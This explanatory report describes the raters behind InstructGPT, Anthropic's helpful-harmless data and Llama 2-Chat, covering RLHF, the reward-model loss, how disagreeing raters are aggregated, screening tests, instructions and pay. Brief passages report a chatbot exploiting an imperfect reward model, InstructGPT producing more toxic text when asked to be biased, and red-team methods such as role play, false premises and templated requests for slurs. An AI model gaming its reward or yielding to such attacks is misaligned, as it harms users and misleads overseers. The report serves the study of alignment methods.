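# Who rated the outputs for InstructGPT, Anthropic's helpful-harmless data and Llama 2

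## How raters' choices train a chatbot

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet, to predict what comes next. With only this training, the model often continues a request as if it were a document instead of answering it. To make a chatbot, developers in the early 2020s paid people to compare the model's responses, trained a second model to predict which response these people would prefer, and then trained the first model to write responses that the second one scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the second model is called the reward model (Anthropic's term is preference model). Research papers call the people who compare responses labelers, annotators or crowdworkers. This report calls them all raters, and a project's rater pool is everyone who produced its data. A comparison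 is one judgement that one response is better than another or, in some tasks, more harmful.

### Three projects

In March 2022, OpenAI published *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes InstructGPT, a version of the company's model GPT-3 meant to do what customers asked. GPT-3 was bad at this. When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote more story assignments. A month later, Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes an assistant meant to be helpful and to resist harmful requests. The paper presents the assistant mainly as a test of training techniques. In July 2023, Meta published *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which covers a family of models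 released to the public for research and commercial use, including the dialogue version Llama 2-Chat.

The reported sizes of the three datasets can't be compared directly, because OpenAI counted prompts (the texts that users type) while Anthropic and Meta counted comparisons between two responses. OpenAI trained its reward model on 33,207 prompts, of which customers wrote 26,584 and raters wrote the rest. For each prompt, a rater ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the total was between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before OpenAI dropped the ties. Anthropic's raters made about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, and Meta's raters made 1,418,091 comparisons. OpenAI's dataset therefore probably contained more pairs than Anthropic's, though pairs from a single ranking are far from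 independent judgements.

### From one prompt to a trained model

Before any ranking began, raters wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The trained model then answers a new prompt several times. The prompt might be a request of the kind OpenAI's customers sent, such as one for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. The answers differ because a language model picks its words partly by chance. One might be a brisk list, another might be gentler and mention burnout, and a third might give seven ideas instead of five. A rater scores each answer from 1 to 7 and then ranks them all.

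The reward model takes a prompt with one response and outputs a single number. OpenAI trained it to reproduce the raters' orderings as closely as possible. In the last step, the chatbot answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI ran 256,000 rounds of this on about 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's scores instead of human labels for every answer. Because the reward model is imperfect, a chatbot trained hard enough against it will find answers that it overrates. OpenAI therefore also subtracted from each score a penalty that grows as the chatbot drifts away from the imitation-trained model it started as.

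Anthropic's raters conversed with the model and, at each turn, chose which of two responses to continue from, which gave about four comparisons per conversation. In red-team tasks, where raters try to make the model behave badly, they chose the *more harmful* response, and the training treated the other one as better. Meta's raters wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two variants of the model, and marked how much better their choice was on a four-step scale. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. In its early rounds, instead of using PPO, Meta had the model write many answers to each prompt and trained it further on the one the reward model scored highest.

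### The loss

A reward model learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly it predicted the raters' choices. For one comparison the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the response the rater preferred, y_l is the response the rater rejected, and r is the reward model's score for a response. The function σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) turns the difference d between two scores into a probability, and log is the natural logarithm.

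Suppose the rater preferred the brisk list, and the half-trained reward model scores it 1.2 and the gentle list 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model gave the rater's choice a probability of σ(1), or 73%. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be only 27% and the loss would be 1.31. Training changes the model's parameters to reduce the loss, and the push to raise the brisk list's score relative to the gentle list's is 2.7 times as strong in the second case.

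The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of value. Meta subtracted a margin from the difference, and made it larger where the rater had marked a clear preference. With a margin of 1 (an invented figure), scores of 1.2 and 0.2 would give σ(0) = 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, and the model would have to move the scores further apart to reduce the loss. Anthropic's raters also recorded how strongly they preferred a response, but Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight.

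The formula also converts the gap between two responses' scores into a prediction of how often raters will choose the higher-scoring one. Bai and colleagues checked these predictions for their helpfulness data and found them very accurate. They concluded that people who use the chatbot will prefer it to a reference model at a predictable rate, provided the rater pool represents those people well.

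### What happens when raters disagree

The loss has no variable for the rater. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model, and the rater's identity is one of its main examples.

In one prompt from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a user writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If 70 of 100 raters always choose the secular reply and 30 always choose the religious one, the total training loss is smallest when σ of the gap between the replies' scores is 0.7, which happens at a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The secular reply then scores 0.85 higher for every user, whatever that user believes.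 A hundred identical raters who each picked the secular reply 70% of the time would have produced the same gap, so the reward model's scores don't distinguish disagreement among raters from indecision in each rater. Because the chatbot's training favours the higher score, it pushes the chatbot toward the secular reply for everybody, rather than toward giving religious replies 30% of the time.

When a third reply is added, a balanced one that mentions faith in passing, training can favor a reply that would lose a majority vote. Suppose 60 raters rank the replies secular, balanced, religious, and the other 40 rank them balanced, religious, secular. The secular reply beats each rival by 60 to 40, so it would win any majority vote. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this kind of training, given unlimited data and evenly drawn pairs, orders responses by Borda count, a voting rule that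 ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others. The secular reply averages 60%. The balanced reply wins 40% of the time against the secular one and 100% against the religious one, so it wins with an average of 70%. If ten of the 40 raters switched to the majority's ranking, the secular reply would win instead, with 70% against 65%, and the chatbot would give everyone that reply.

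The balanced reply may well be the best of the three, so Borda count is not obviously a bad rule. But it counts how many people prefer one reply to another and ignores how much the choice matters to each of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers come mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which helps most users a little but greatly harms the few who needed the information.

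Such splits are hard to detect in the usual data, which consist of choices between two responses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the theory, cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal what mixture of rater types produced them; that takes rankings of three or more responses. OpenAI's raters did produce such rankings, but the loss function used in training broke them into pairs. To save money, OpenAI also had most comparisons judged by only one rater each. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged the problem and wrote that when a text affects a minority group in particular, it may be right to give more weight to raters from that group.

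### Why the rater might matter, and what else does

How much this matters depends on how much raters' choices vary with who they are. On many prompts they probably vary little, because a rater anywhere can check whether a response gives five ideas when asked for five. Ouyang and colleagues expected problems with tasks that call for a value judgement, which a rater's beliefs, cultural background and personal history may influence. Such prompts were a small part of their reward-model training set: 1.1% asked for a moral judgement, 7.7% asked for opinionated content and 6.9% contained sensitive material. Language also narrows the pool. At least 96% of OpenAI's data was in English, and raters sometimes ran simple instructions in other languages through a translation service before judging the answers. Culture can also affect how raters read ordinary words, and OpenAI's guidelines reminded them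 that "football" need not mean the American game.

When responses do differ in values, people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India everyday prompts with replies picked to range from secular to traditional, or from emphasizing self-expression to emphasizing security. Preferences varied widely within each country, so knowing raters' nationalities would not be enough to tell what they preferred. Expertise can matter too. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared crowdworkers with domain experts on 2,885 pairs of responses where each group agreed internally. The two groups preferred opposite responses in 9.2% of the pairs, though both ranked the six models under test in the same order. The disagreement over pairs probably matters more for RLHF than the matching rankings, because a reward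 model learns from individual comparisons, but Jha did not train one to test this.

Raters are also only one of several influences on a chatbot. They can choose only from the replies the model gives them, and these may not vary much. When Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four replies from current models, 60 to 80% of the sets contained no reply that leaned toward traditional values, or none that leaned toward security. A devout rater who sees four secular condolences cannot choose a religious one. The developer's instructions also matter. InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility. The prompts are another influence. For InstructGPT, they came largely from OpenAI's customers, who for most of the project were admitted from a waiting list that had started with the company's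 own employees. Meta mixed public datasets, including Anthropic's, into the training of its reward models, so some of the judgements behind Llama 2-Chat came from people whom Anthropic had paid. A chatbot's habit is therefore weak evidence about its raters until someone has ruled out these other influences.

### The labour platforms

Anthropic got about 80% of its data through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for very small jobs. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*, a customer posted a task with a fixed reward, a worker completed it, and the customer then had 30 days to approve the work and pay, or to reject it. The reward was often a few cents, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Anthropic invited workers in the United States with "Master" status, which Amazon gave to people with a long record of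 approved work. Anthropic also tried MTurk's general and international workforce, but spot-checks suggested that the data was considerably worse. Amazon closed the marketplace on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic both used Upwork, a marketplace for hiring freelancers, often by the hour. Bai and colleagues found that hourly pay made it easier to encourage very good conversations, but that MTurk workers, who were paid per task, produced data much faster.

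OpenAI's other source of raters was Scale AI, a vendor (a company that supplies raters or their labels to developers). Scale started out with large numbers of contractors who labelled text and images for earlier AI systems, and later added better-paid ones with doctorates or nursing degrees (Fortune, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, 2025). The Meta deal in that headline was a $14.3 billion investment in Scale (OODA Loop, *Scale AI to Cut 14% of Staff Following Meta Investment*). It came two years after Llama 2, whose vendors Meta never named, and is not evidence that Scale's contractors rated that model.

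## How OpenAI and Anthropic recruited and instructed their raters

Nearly everything public about the raters for InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant comes from the companies' own papers. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI. The same contractors wrote the example answers, ranked the responses that trained the reward model, and did the main evaluations of the finished chatbot. As a check, OpenAI asked a separate group that had produced no training data to repeat some of the grading.

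Earlier projects of this kind had mostly asked people to compare summaries. OpenAI's customers sent in a much wider range of requests, some on controversial subjects. The researchers therefore designed a test to find raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text.

### OpenAI's screening test

The test had four parts. In the first, candidates flagged sensitive text in a set of prompts and responses. The researchers defined sensitive text as anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental or political text. They had labelled the same set themselves and measured how often a candidate's labels matched theirs. In the second part, candidates ranked several responses to customers' prompts by overall quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own labels. In the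 third, candidates wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance, and the researchers rated each answer from 1 to 7. Finally, the researchers asked candidates, "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?"

OpenAI set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on both flagging and ranking, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. Because a self-assessment has no right answer, Ouyang and colleagues made the final choice of raters subjectively, using anonymised results.

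It is hard to tell how strict 75% was. Two people choosing between two responses at random would agree half the time. In an earlier project on summaries, even researchers agreed only 73% of the time, so 75% looks like a demanding standard for rankings. For flagging, the difficulty depends on how much of the test set was sensitive, which OpenAI did not report. If 30% of the items were sensitive, a candidate who flagged nothing would agree with the researchers on 70% of them. OpenAI also did not report how many people took the test or how many fell short.

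OpenAI asked candidates about topics and cultural groups because it wanted a team whose members could, between them, recognise sensitive content in many areas. It relied on what candidates said they could recognise rather than their demographics because, Ouyang and colleagues wrote, it could not hire by demographic criteria "for legal reasons". They did not name a law, but probably had US anti-discrimination rules in mind.

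This is a weak substitute, because someone can feel able to recognise insults against Filipinos without being Filipino, and can also be wrong about it. OpenAI published no tally of the answers, so outsiders can't tell which groups the team thought it could cover. The flagging test may even have worked against the breadth OpenAI wanted, because a candidate who recognised an insult the researchers had missed would have lost a point for it. OpenAI could still have hired such a person because its cutoffs were soft, but whether it ever did is unknown.

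More generally, a test of agreement doesn't separate carelessness from a difference in taste. A candidate who misreads the prompts and a careful candidate who prefers blunter answers could both match the researchers on only 65% of rankings, so a cutoff removes some candidates of each kind. For most of what OpenAI's customers asked, carelessness is probably the likelier explanation for low agreement, since few prompts called for a value judgement. But people disagree in good faith about whether a political joke is offensive, so on sensitive text the test would have tended to select raters whose sense of offence resembled the researchers' own.

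### What OpenAI told its raters

OpenAI trained new raters on the project, wrote detailed instructions for each task, and answered questions in a shared chat room. It kept the team of full-time contractors small to make this contact easier. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had trained InstructGPT on their own preferences as well as the raters', because they wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases.

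The close contact mattered more because most comparisons had only one rater, so OpenAI usually could not catch a poor ranking by comparing it with another rater's. If the 40 raters had split the 33,207 training prompts equally, each would have ranked the responses to about 830 of them. OpenAI had to rely on having chosen good raters and on their asking when they were unsure. It also generally told them to skip prompts that were very unclear or that needed expertise they lacked.

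OpenAI at first asked raters whether a response was "potentially harmful". It dropped this question because raters had to speculate about how somebody would use the text, and they could not see where a customer's prompt had come from or who would read the answer. It instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the response contained violent content, denigrated a protected class, or would be inappropriate for a customer assistant.

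OpenAI also told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Suppose a user asks for a persuasive leaflet about a miracle cure that does not work. A rater following the training instructions would rank a well-written leaflet above a refusal. In the final evaluation, the same rater should usually rank the refusal higher.

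Ouyang and colleagues wrote that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about, but that training for them would have meant difficult decisions about when the model should refuse. A request that is dangerous in one application may be legitimate in another, and a model trained to refuse may also turn down innocent requests. They left the problem for later work and let InstructGPT comply with harmful requests. As a result, when they told the models to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

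In OpenAI's main result, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but they were judging by different priorities from the ones behind the training data. If anything, this makes the result more impressive, because InstructGPT won by a standard that its raters had not put first in training. It also makes the figure a poor measure of how faithfully the model had learned its raters' choices.

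OpenAI used a screening test to find people who were good at noticing harm, but then asked them to rank harmlessness below helpfulness. Their skill was still useful for writing answers to sensitive prompts and for the final evaluations, though it probably influenced the reward model less than the screening test alone would suggest.

The instructions printed in Ouyang and colleagues' paper come from the final evaluations, so they don't show what raters read while producing the training data. They are still the best evidence of how closely OpenAI directed its raters. Under these instructions, a helpful response answers the question the user meant to ask, even if it was badly worded, and does not assume that "the president" is the American one. A truthful response corrects a false premise. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, "It's not totally clear" is a bad answer because she never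 did. A harmless response does not denigrate a group, promote illegal activity or give bad real-world advice.

When these aims conflicted, a rater could prefer a less truthful or less harmless response only if it was much more helpful, it was only slightly worse in the other respects, and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as therapy, loan applications or legal advice. For borderline cases, OpenAI told raters to ask which response they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. The answer again depends partly on the rater's own taste, since people want different things from an assistant.

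### What OpenAI paid

Ouyang and colleagues did not publish their pay rates. In the author checklist included with their NeurIPS paper (NeurIPS is a machine-learning conference), they answered "No" to the item on hourly wages and total spending on participants. They also answered "No" to describing risks to participants and linking to any ethics board approval. That answer does not establish whether a board reviewed the work.

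OpenAI published a satisfaction survey that 19 raters answered. Seventeen agreed that the pay was fair, and two were neutral. All 19 found the instructions clear and were glad to have done the work, though six called it repetitive. The survey was anonymous, which makes the answers more credible, but it was voluntary, and about half the team did not reply. Raters who resented the pay may have been less likely to stay in the job or to answer the survey.

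Geo News reported in *$15/hour contractors fuelling ChatGPT's power* that Alexej Savreux and other contractors who trained OpenAI's systems earned from $15 an hour, without benefits. Ouyang and colleagues thanked a rater of the same name at the end of their paper, so Savreux very likely worked on InstructGPT. TechSpot carried a similar story and credited it to NBC News, which had interviewed two OpenAI contractors. The two reports therefore probably share one origin and should not count as independent confirmation. Both also concern later work on ChatGPT, and the InstructGPT raters may not all have earned $15 an hour, since some lived in countries with much lower wages.

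### How Anthropic chose its raters

Bai and colleagues conjectured that people who wrote well and had more interesting conversations with the model would tend to be better judges of its responses. Writing is also easier to check, because a researcher can quickly form a view of the writer from a few conversations, whereas checking that person's choices means judging every pair of responses again.

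Anthropic's researchers assessed only the most prolific of the workers with Master status who took part on MTurk, roughly 20 people who together had produced about 80% of the data. They judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, then drew up a list of select workers, whom they kept on for the rest of the project. They banned a small number of people whose data was very poor. They also hired raters on Upwork, after a similarly light check.

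The first filter was therefore the number of conversations a worker held. A thoughtful MTurk worker who stopped after ten would not have been assessed, though those conversations could still have gone into the training set.

Bai and colleagues knew that this was unusual. Researchers commonly control the quality of labels by carefully labeling a small set of "golden" items, mixing them into everyone's work, and comparing each rater's labels with their own and with other raters' labels. This works less well when each rater is having a different conversation. Anthropic tried having raters review one another's conversations, but found that agreement was a poor guide to quality because choosing between two responses became harder as conversations became more sophisticated. Reviewers might agree nearly every time with a rater who asked for pancake recipes, and much less often with one who asked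 whether to report a colleague for fraud. Judging raters by agreement would then penalize the one who had the better conversation. Anthropic was also updating its models frequently, so the responses being compared kept changing.

The same passage contains some evidence against the original conjecture that good writers are better judges. Anthropic considered using raters' performance as reviewers to gauge the quality of their own conversations, but the reviewers' scores matched poorly with the researchers' spot-checks of those conversations. One would expect a closer match if the conjecture were true. The review scores were noisy, so this is not strong evidence, but Bai and colleagues reported nothing stronger in favour of the conjecture.

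Anthropic had another reason to want good writers. Its raters wrote their own side of every conversation, so a dull or careless writer would have produced dull or careless prompts, however well that person chose between the responses. Selecting for writing would have made less sense for OpenAI, whose raters mostly ranked answers to customers' prompts.

### Who did the work at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues had two groups of raters by the time they wrote their paper. Around 30 select workers, roughly half from Upwork and half from MTurk, regularly received high-priority tasks. The general workers, all from MTurk, received tasks less regularly, mainly for red-teaming.

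Within the select group, MTurk workers usually made 80 to 85% of the comparisons in a given week and Upwork hires made the rest. The group had about as many MTurk workers as Upwork hires, so the average MTurk worker made four to six times as many comparisons. Bai and colleagues attributed this to MTurk workers choosing to take on more tasks and to payment per task, which encouraged them to keep conversations short.

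Late in the project, Anthropic also let its Upwork hires rewrite a response, and it recorded the rewritten version as better than the original. This affected less than 10% of the data from that stage.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the red-team tasks more fully. Anthropic collected this data between November 2021 and June 2022, so some of it postdates the April 2022 paper on the assistant. The project involved 324 people in the United States, 307 from MTurk and 17 from Upwork. Again, a minority did most of the work, with about 50 people carrying out about 80% of the attacks. The main findings about which models were hardest to attack held up when Ganguli and colleagues accounted for the most prolific raters and for differences in skill. This makes those findings more credible, but the idea of harm in the training data still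 depends heavily on those 50 people.

Bai and colleagues wrote that they had tried to pay everyone significantly above California's minimum wage, which was $15 an hour in 2022. Ganguli and colleagues reported that, for red-team tasks, MTurk workers received between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could complete at least two sets an hour, which comes to at least $15 to $19 an hour. Upwork hires received $20 an hour. At the lowest rate, an MTurk worker who completed only two sets an hour would have earned exactly the minimum wage, not significantly more. Anthropic raised its rates when raters pointed out that some models responded slowly, and it often paid bonuses to MTurk workers who had lost time to technical faults.

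Payment per task also affected what people wrote. Some red-team raters found a template, such as asking for an insulting term starting with a given letter for some group, and reused it with different groups and letters. This was a sensible way to earn more per hour, but it filled part of the dataset with near-copies of the same attack.

### What Anthropic's raters understood by "helpful" and "harmful"

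Bai and colleagues wrote that they did not aim to define helpfulness and harmlessness, and mostly let raters interpret the words as they saw fit. They hoped that a large and varied dataset, with some wisdom of the crowd, would be as valuable as a smaller one they had checked more thoroughly. Ganguli and colleagues likewise left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective. They asked red-team raters to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation, and let each rater decide which response was worse.

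Anthropic gave its raters a good deal of guidance. A pop-up window showed basic instructions, and for helpfulness tasks it linked to a longer page with worked examples. In one, a user asks what it costs to fly from Dallas to Atlanta. Anthropic called an exact price of $317 a terrible response, because the model had no way to look it up. A response that admitted this was good, and one that also gave a rough estimate was better. In another example, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to a cat, and the model claims to have a son, Cody, who is an expert on animals, and passes on his tips. Anthropic marked this as dishonest, since the model has no son. It told raters to check specific claims, to distrust any web link, and never to reward the model for saying something false. It also wanted the assistant to be polite, to avoid idle chatter, and to refuse highly inappropriate requests.

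Select workers received more guidance than this. Anthropic talked to them every day on Slack, where researchers announced tasks and discussed difficult cases. Partway through the project, they posted a list of ideas for more advanced conversations. For helpfulness, they suggested asking the model whether it had a family and encouraging it to admit to being an AI. For harmlessness, one idea was to ask why it is important to put machine screws in pasta, so that the model might learn to contradict the user. The researchers also suggested treating confident factual mistakes as harmful, which partly defined a word that Anthropic had otherwise left open.

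Anthropic's guidance to raters mostly concerned honesty, directness and tone, and it was clear and forceful on those subjects. The published excerpts offer little guidance on questions that divide people politically or morally. If one response defended a strict religious upbringing and the other criticised it, the rater had to decide which was more helpful. Anthropic therefore largely left raters to judge contested values "as they saw fit", but gave them firm guidance on made-up facts.

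Raters did not always follow even clear guidance. Bai and colleagues reported that raters often preferred responses with web links that did not work, which they could have discovered by clicking. The researchers had not expected much fact-checking. Written instructions, including OpenAI's, are therefore better evidence of what a company wanted from its raters than of what the raters did.

### The two approaches compared

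The table draws on the accounts by Ouyang and colleagues, Bai and colleagues, and Ganguli and colleagues, with the press report on OpenAI's pay.

| | OpenAI (InstructGPT) | Anthropic (helpful and harmless data) |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Upwork and Scale AI | MTurk (about 80% of the data) and Upwork |
| Country | Mostly the United States and Southeast Asia | United States for MTurk workers and all red-team raters; no country given for other Upwork hires |
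| Number | About 40 | About 30 select workers plus a larger general group; 324 people in the red-team project |
| Selection | Four-part test, mainly of agreement with researchers and of written answers to sensitive prompts | Master status on MTurk; for select workers, high output and spot-checks of writing |
| Pay | Unpublished; from $15 an hour according to a later press report | Red-team tasks: $7.50 to $9.50 per five conversations on MTurk, $20 an hour on Upwork |
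| Instructions | Detailed, with helpfulness first in training and truthfulness and harmlessness first in evaluation | Short pop-up, with a longer page of examples for helpfulness tasks; "harmful" mostly left to raters |
| Contact with researchers | Onboarding and a shared chat room | Daily contact on Slack for select workers |

The main difference is that OpenAI tested raters for agreement with its researchers, while Anthropic tested them for writing ability. Anthropic compared its raters' choices with its researchers' only in retrospect, and found that they agreed about 63% of the time, well below OpenAI's 75% cutoff. The figures come from different tasks and are only loosely comparable, but a gap in this direction is to be expected when only one company selects for agreement.

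OpenAI's test suits a company that knows how its chatbot should behave and wants raters who apply its standards consistently. A company that wants to learn what people prefer should avoid turning away raters who disagree with it, so Anthropic's method suits that purpose better, though imperfectly. Anthropic's researchers decided what counted as a sophisticated conversation, and they probably favoured fluent, well-educated writers of English. They also chose from a small number of Americans who had time to do a great deal of piecework.

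Despite their differences, both companies kept a small core of raters in regular contact with researchers and told raters to reward answers that did not claim too much certainty.

### How far to trust the companies' accounts

The companies are the best source on some questions, such as what OpenAI asked its candidates and what Anthropic posted on Slack, because nobody else knows. They also reported some unflattering details, such as Anthropic's low agreement rate and OpenAI's reversal of priorities, which a company that only wanted to look good would probably have left out.

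A few claims can be checked against other facts. Ouyang and colleagues thanked 39 raters by name, which fits a team of about 40. Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 red-team conversations. These would have cost between about $58,000 and $74,000 at the MTurk rates, and the paper's figure for the crowdworkers is $60,000 or more. Anthropic also released the conversations, with an anonymous number for each rater and a label for those from Upwork, so anyone can count each person's share of the work. The numbers run from 0 to 318, which makes 319 raters instead of 324. Five people may be missing because Anthropic removed conversations that might have contained personal information. OpenAI did not release its comparisons, so no one can do a similar count for InstructGPT.

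The accounts are much weaker evidence that the methods worked. Neither company reported training a reward model on the choices of people it did not select, whether candidates who had failed OpenAI's test or people whose writing Anthropic disliked. Without such a comparison, a good chatbot shows only that the selection did no great damage. Readers also can't tell from the papers how much of a model's behaviour came from the raters and how much from their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the effect of different instructions on the data and the resulting model needed more study.

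A company also chooses which workers to describe. BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (January 2023) summarised a TIME magazine investigation that found workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of abuse and violence for OpenAI for less than $2 an hour. The InstructGPT paper doesn't mention these workers, but that doesn't make its account of the 40 contractors false, because the workers in Kenya were helping to build a content filter for ChatGPT rather than ranking InstructGPT's responses.

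## What Meta disclosed about Llama 2's raters

Touvron and colleagues said a good deal about the tasks and tests Meta gave its raters, but very little about who the raters were. Meta recruited them through outside platforms and vendors. Like OpenAI's raters, they wrote example answers as well as comparing outputs.

Meta first tried public collections of example answers, but found that many of them lacked variety and quality. It set aside millions of these and paid for fewer, better ones, for which a rater wrote both the prompt and the answer. In one example, the rater requested a poem to help remember the first ten chemical elements and wrote the poem. In another, the rater requested a brutal, foul-mouthed roast and wrote a polite refusal as the answer.

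Meta stopped collecting written examples after 27,540. When the researchers closely examined 180 of them, they found that the trained model's own answers were often as good as the raters'. Thomas Scialom, one of the project's leaders, told the podcast Latent Space that he had planned to buy about 100,000 more, but a few weeks into the project an evaluation found that the model usually wrote better answers than the raters did. Scialom wondered whether the raters were bad, but decided after looking at their work that the model was good. Meta then put most of its effort into collecting comparisons of answers.

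### The comparisons

Raters had to choose one response even if the two seemed equally good, and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta collected these judgements in 14 weekly batches. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first week to 249,356 in the last, as Meta added raters and the existing ones got faster. The last seven batches contain 80% of the 1,418,091 comparisons.

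Over the same weeks, the choices became harder because Meta kept replacing the models that produced the responses with better ones. Raters increasingly marked their choice as only negligibly better or unsure. Touvron and colleagues also found that raters agreed less often when the two responses were similar. Most of Meta's data therefore came from the weeks with the most close choices, which a rater's personal taste can affect more.

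Meta wrote separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, since a response can do well on one and badly on the other. Detailed instructions for making a bomb, for example, might be helpful but would be unsafe. In safety tasks, raters wrote prompts meant to draw out a bad response and then chose the safest response they got. The guidelines listed topics to try, such as crime, self-harm, and medical or financial advice from an unqualified source. They also listed ways of asking, such as role play, false premises and deliberate misspellings. A good response would deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks to the user, and then add more information if possible.

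Meta told raters who wrote answers themselves to put harmlessness above helpfulness if a prompt could lead to a problematic response. OpenAI had told its raters to do the opposite when they produced training data for InstructGPT.

In safety tasks, raters also recorded which responses were safe. Meta discarded every pair in which a rater had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. Touvron and colleagues explained that they believed people would prefer the safer response. If a rater marked a frank answer about drug doses as unsafe but still preferred it to a safe refusal, Meta would not have used that preference to train the reward model.

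In the safety data that Meta kept, the preferred response was safe and the other was unsafe in 18% of the pairs. Both were safe in 47% and both were unsafe in 35%, so in 82% of the pairs the rater had to make a finer judgement than safe or unsafe.

### How Meta selected and checked its raters

Candidates had to pass four tests. The first was a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, and candidates needed at least 90% on its opening part to continue. The second had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking answers, and two pieces of writing. Candidates had to match Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and score 4 out of 5 for the writing. In the third, they graded and ranked responses in 31 questions that members of Meta's team had also answered, and had to agree with the team on more than 26. In the fourth, they wrote answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts and needed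 an average score above 4.

Meta's 31-question test was probably stricter than OpenAI's soft cutoff of 75% agreement. If the questions were independent and equally hard, a candidate who typically agreed with Meta's team 75% of the time would have had only about an 8% chance of getting 27 or more right. The comparison is loose because the two companies asked different questions, but Meta, like OpenAI, clearly selected people who shared its researchers' judgements.

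Content managers reviewed the raters' work by hand and approved what Meta would use for training. They checked that each answer followed the prompt, fitted the rest of the conversation, contained no writing errors and broke none of Meta's content rules. They could correct small mistakes themselves, but they rejected answers with larger problems and explained what was wrong. Meta probably supervised its raters' written answers more closely than their comparisons, because these checks suit writing much better and reviewing 1.4 million comparisons by hand would have been an enormous job.

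Touvron and colleagues published figures on rater agreement for the evaluations of the finished models, but not for the training data. Three people judged each item, and their agreement was scored on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 for helpfulness and from 0.70 to 0.95 for safety. Agreement on safety was lower for models that broke the rules more often, so the high safety scores are probably due partly to most responses being plainly harmless. The helpfulness scores suggest that people often disagreed about which answer was better, even under shared instructions.

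### What Meta left out

Touvron and colleagues described how they collected the data without naming the vendors or giving the raters' number, countries of residence, pay or demographics. In the acknowledgements, they named 15 people inside Meta who organised the annotation and quality control, but thanked the raters only as a group. OpenAI had thanked 39 of its raters by name.

The batch sizes allow a rough guess at the number of raters. For each comparison in the last week, a rater had to write a message, read two responses, typically about 200 words each, and choose between them. If this took three to five minutes, that week's 249,356 comparisons would have required about 300 to 500 people working 40 hours each, and more if many worked part-time. Meta's pool was therefore probably at least several times as large as OpenAI's team of about 40. A larger pool depends less on any one person's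 taste, but it is not necessarily more varied, because a vendor can hire 500 people in one city.

Scialom told Latent Space that Meta collected no annotations for code, reasoning or languages other than English. Together with the grammar test, this suggests that the raters were fluent in English. Fluency is weak evidence of where they lived, since vendors can find fluent English speakers in Kenya, India and the Philippines as well as in the United States.

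One passage in the paper mentions the demographics of Meta's red-teamers, a group of more than 350 people that included employees, contractors and outside vendors. Touvron and colleagues wrote that they came from a variety of socioeconomic, gender, ethnic and racial groups, but the passage gives no figures for these groups. Meta used some of the red-teaming data in training, so the red-teamers did influence Llama 2-Chat. The passage does not describe the raters who made the 1.4 million comparisons.

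### Why the missing vendor names matter

While collecting the written examples, Touvron and colleagues noticed that different platforms and vendors could lead to "markedly different downstream model performance". They concluded that developers should check the data they buy. Their observation also means that Meta's choice of vendors affected how its chatbot turned out, but Meta did not name them.

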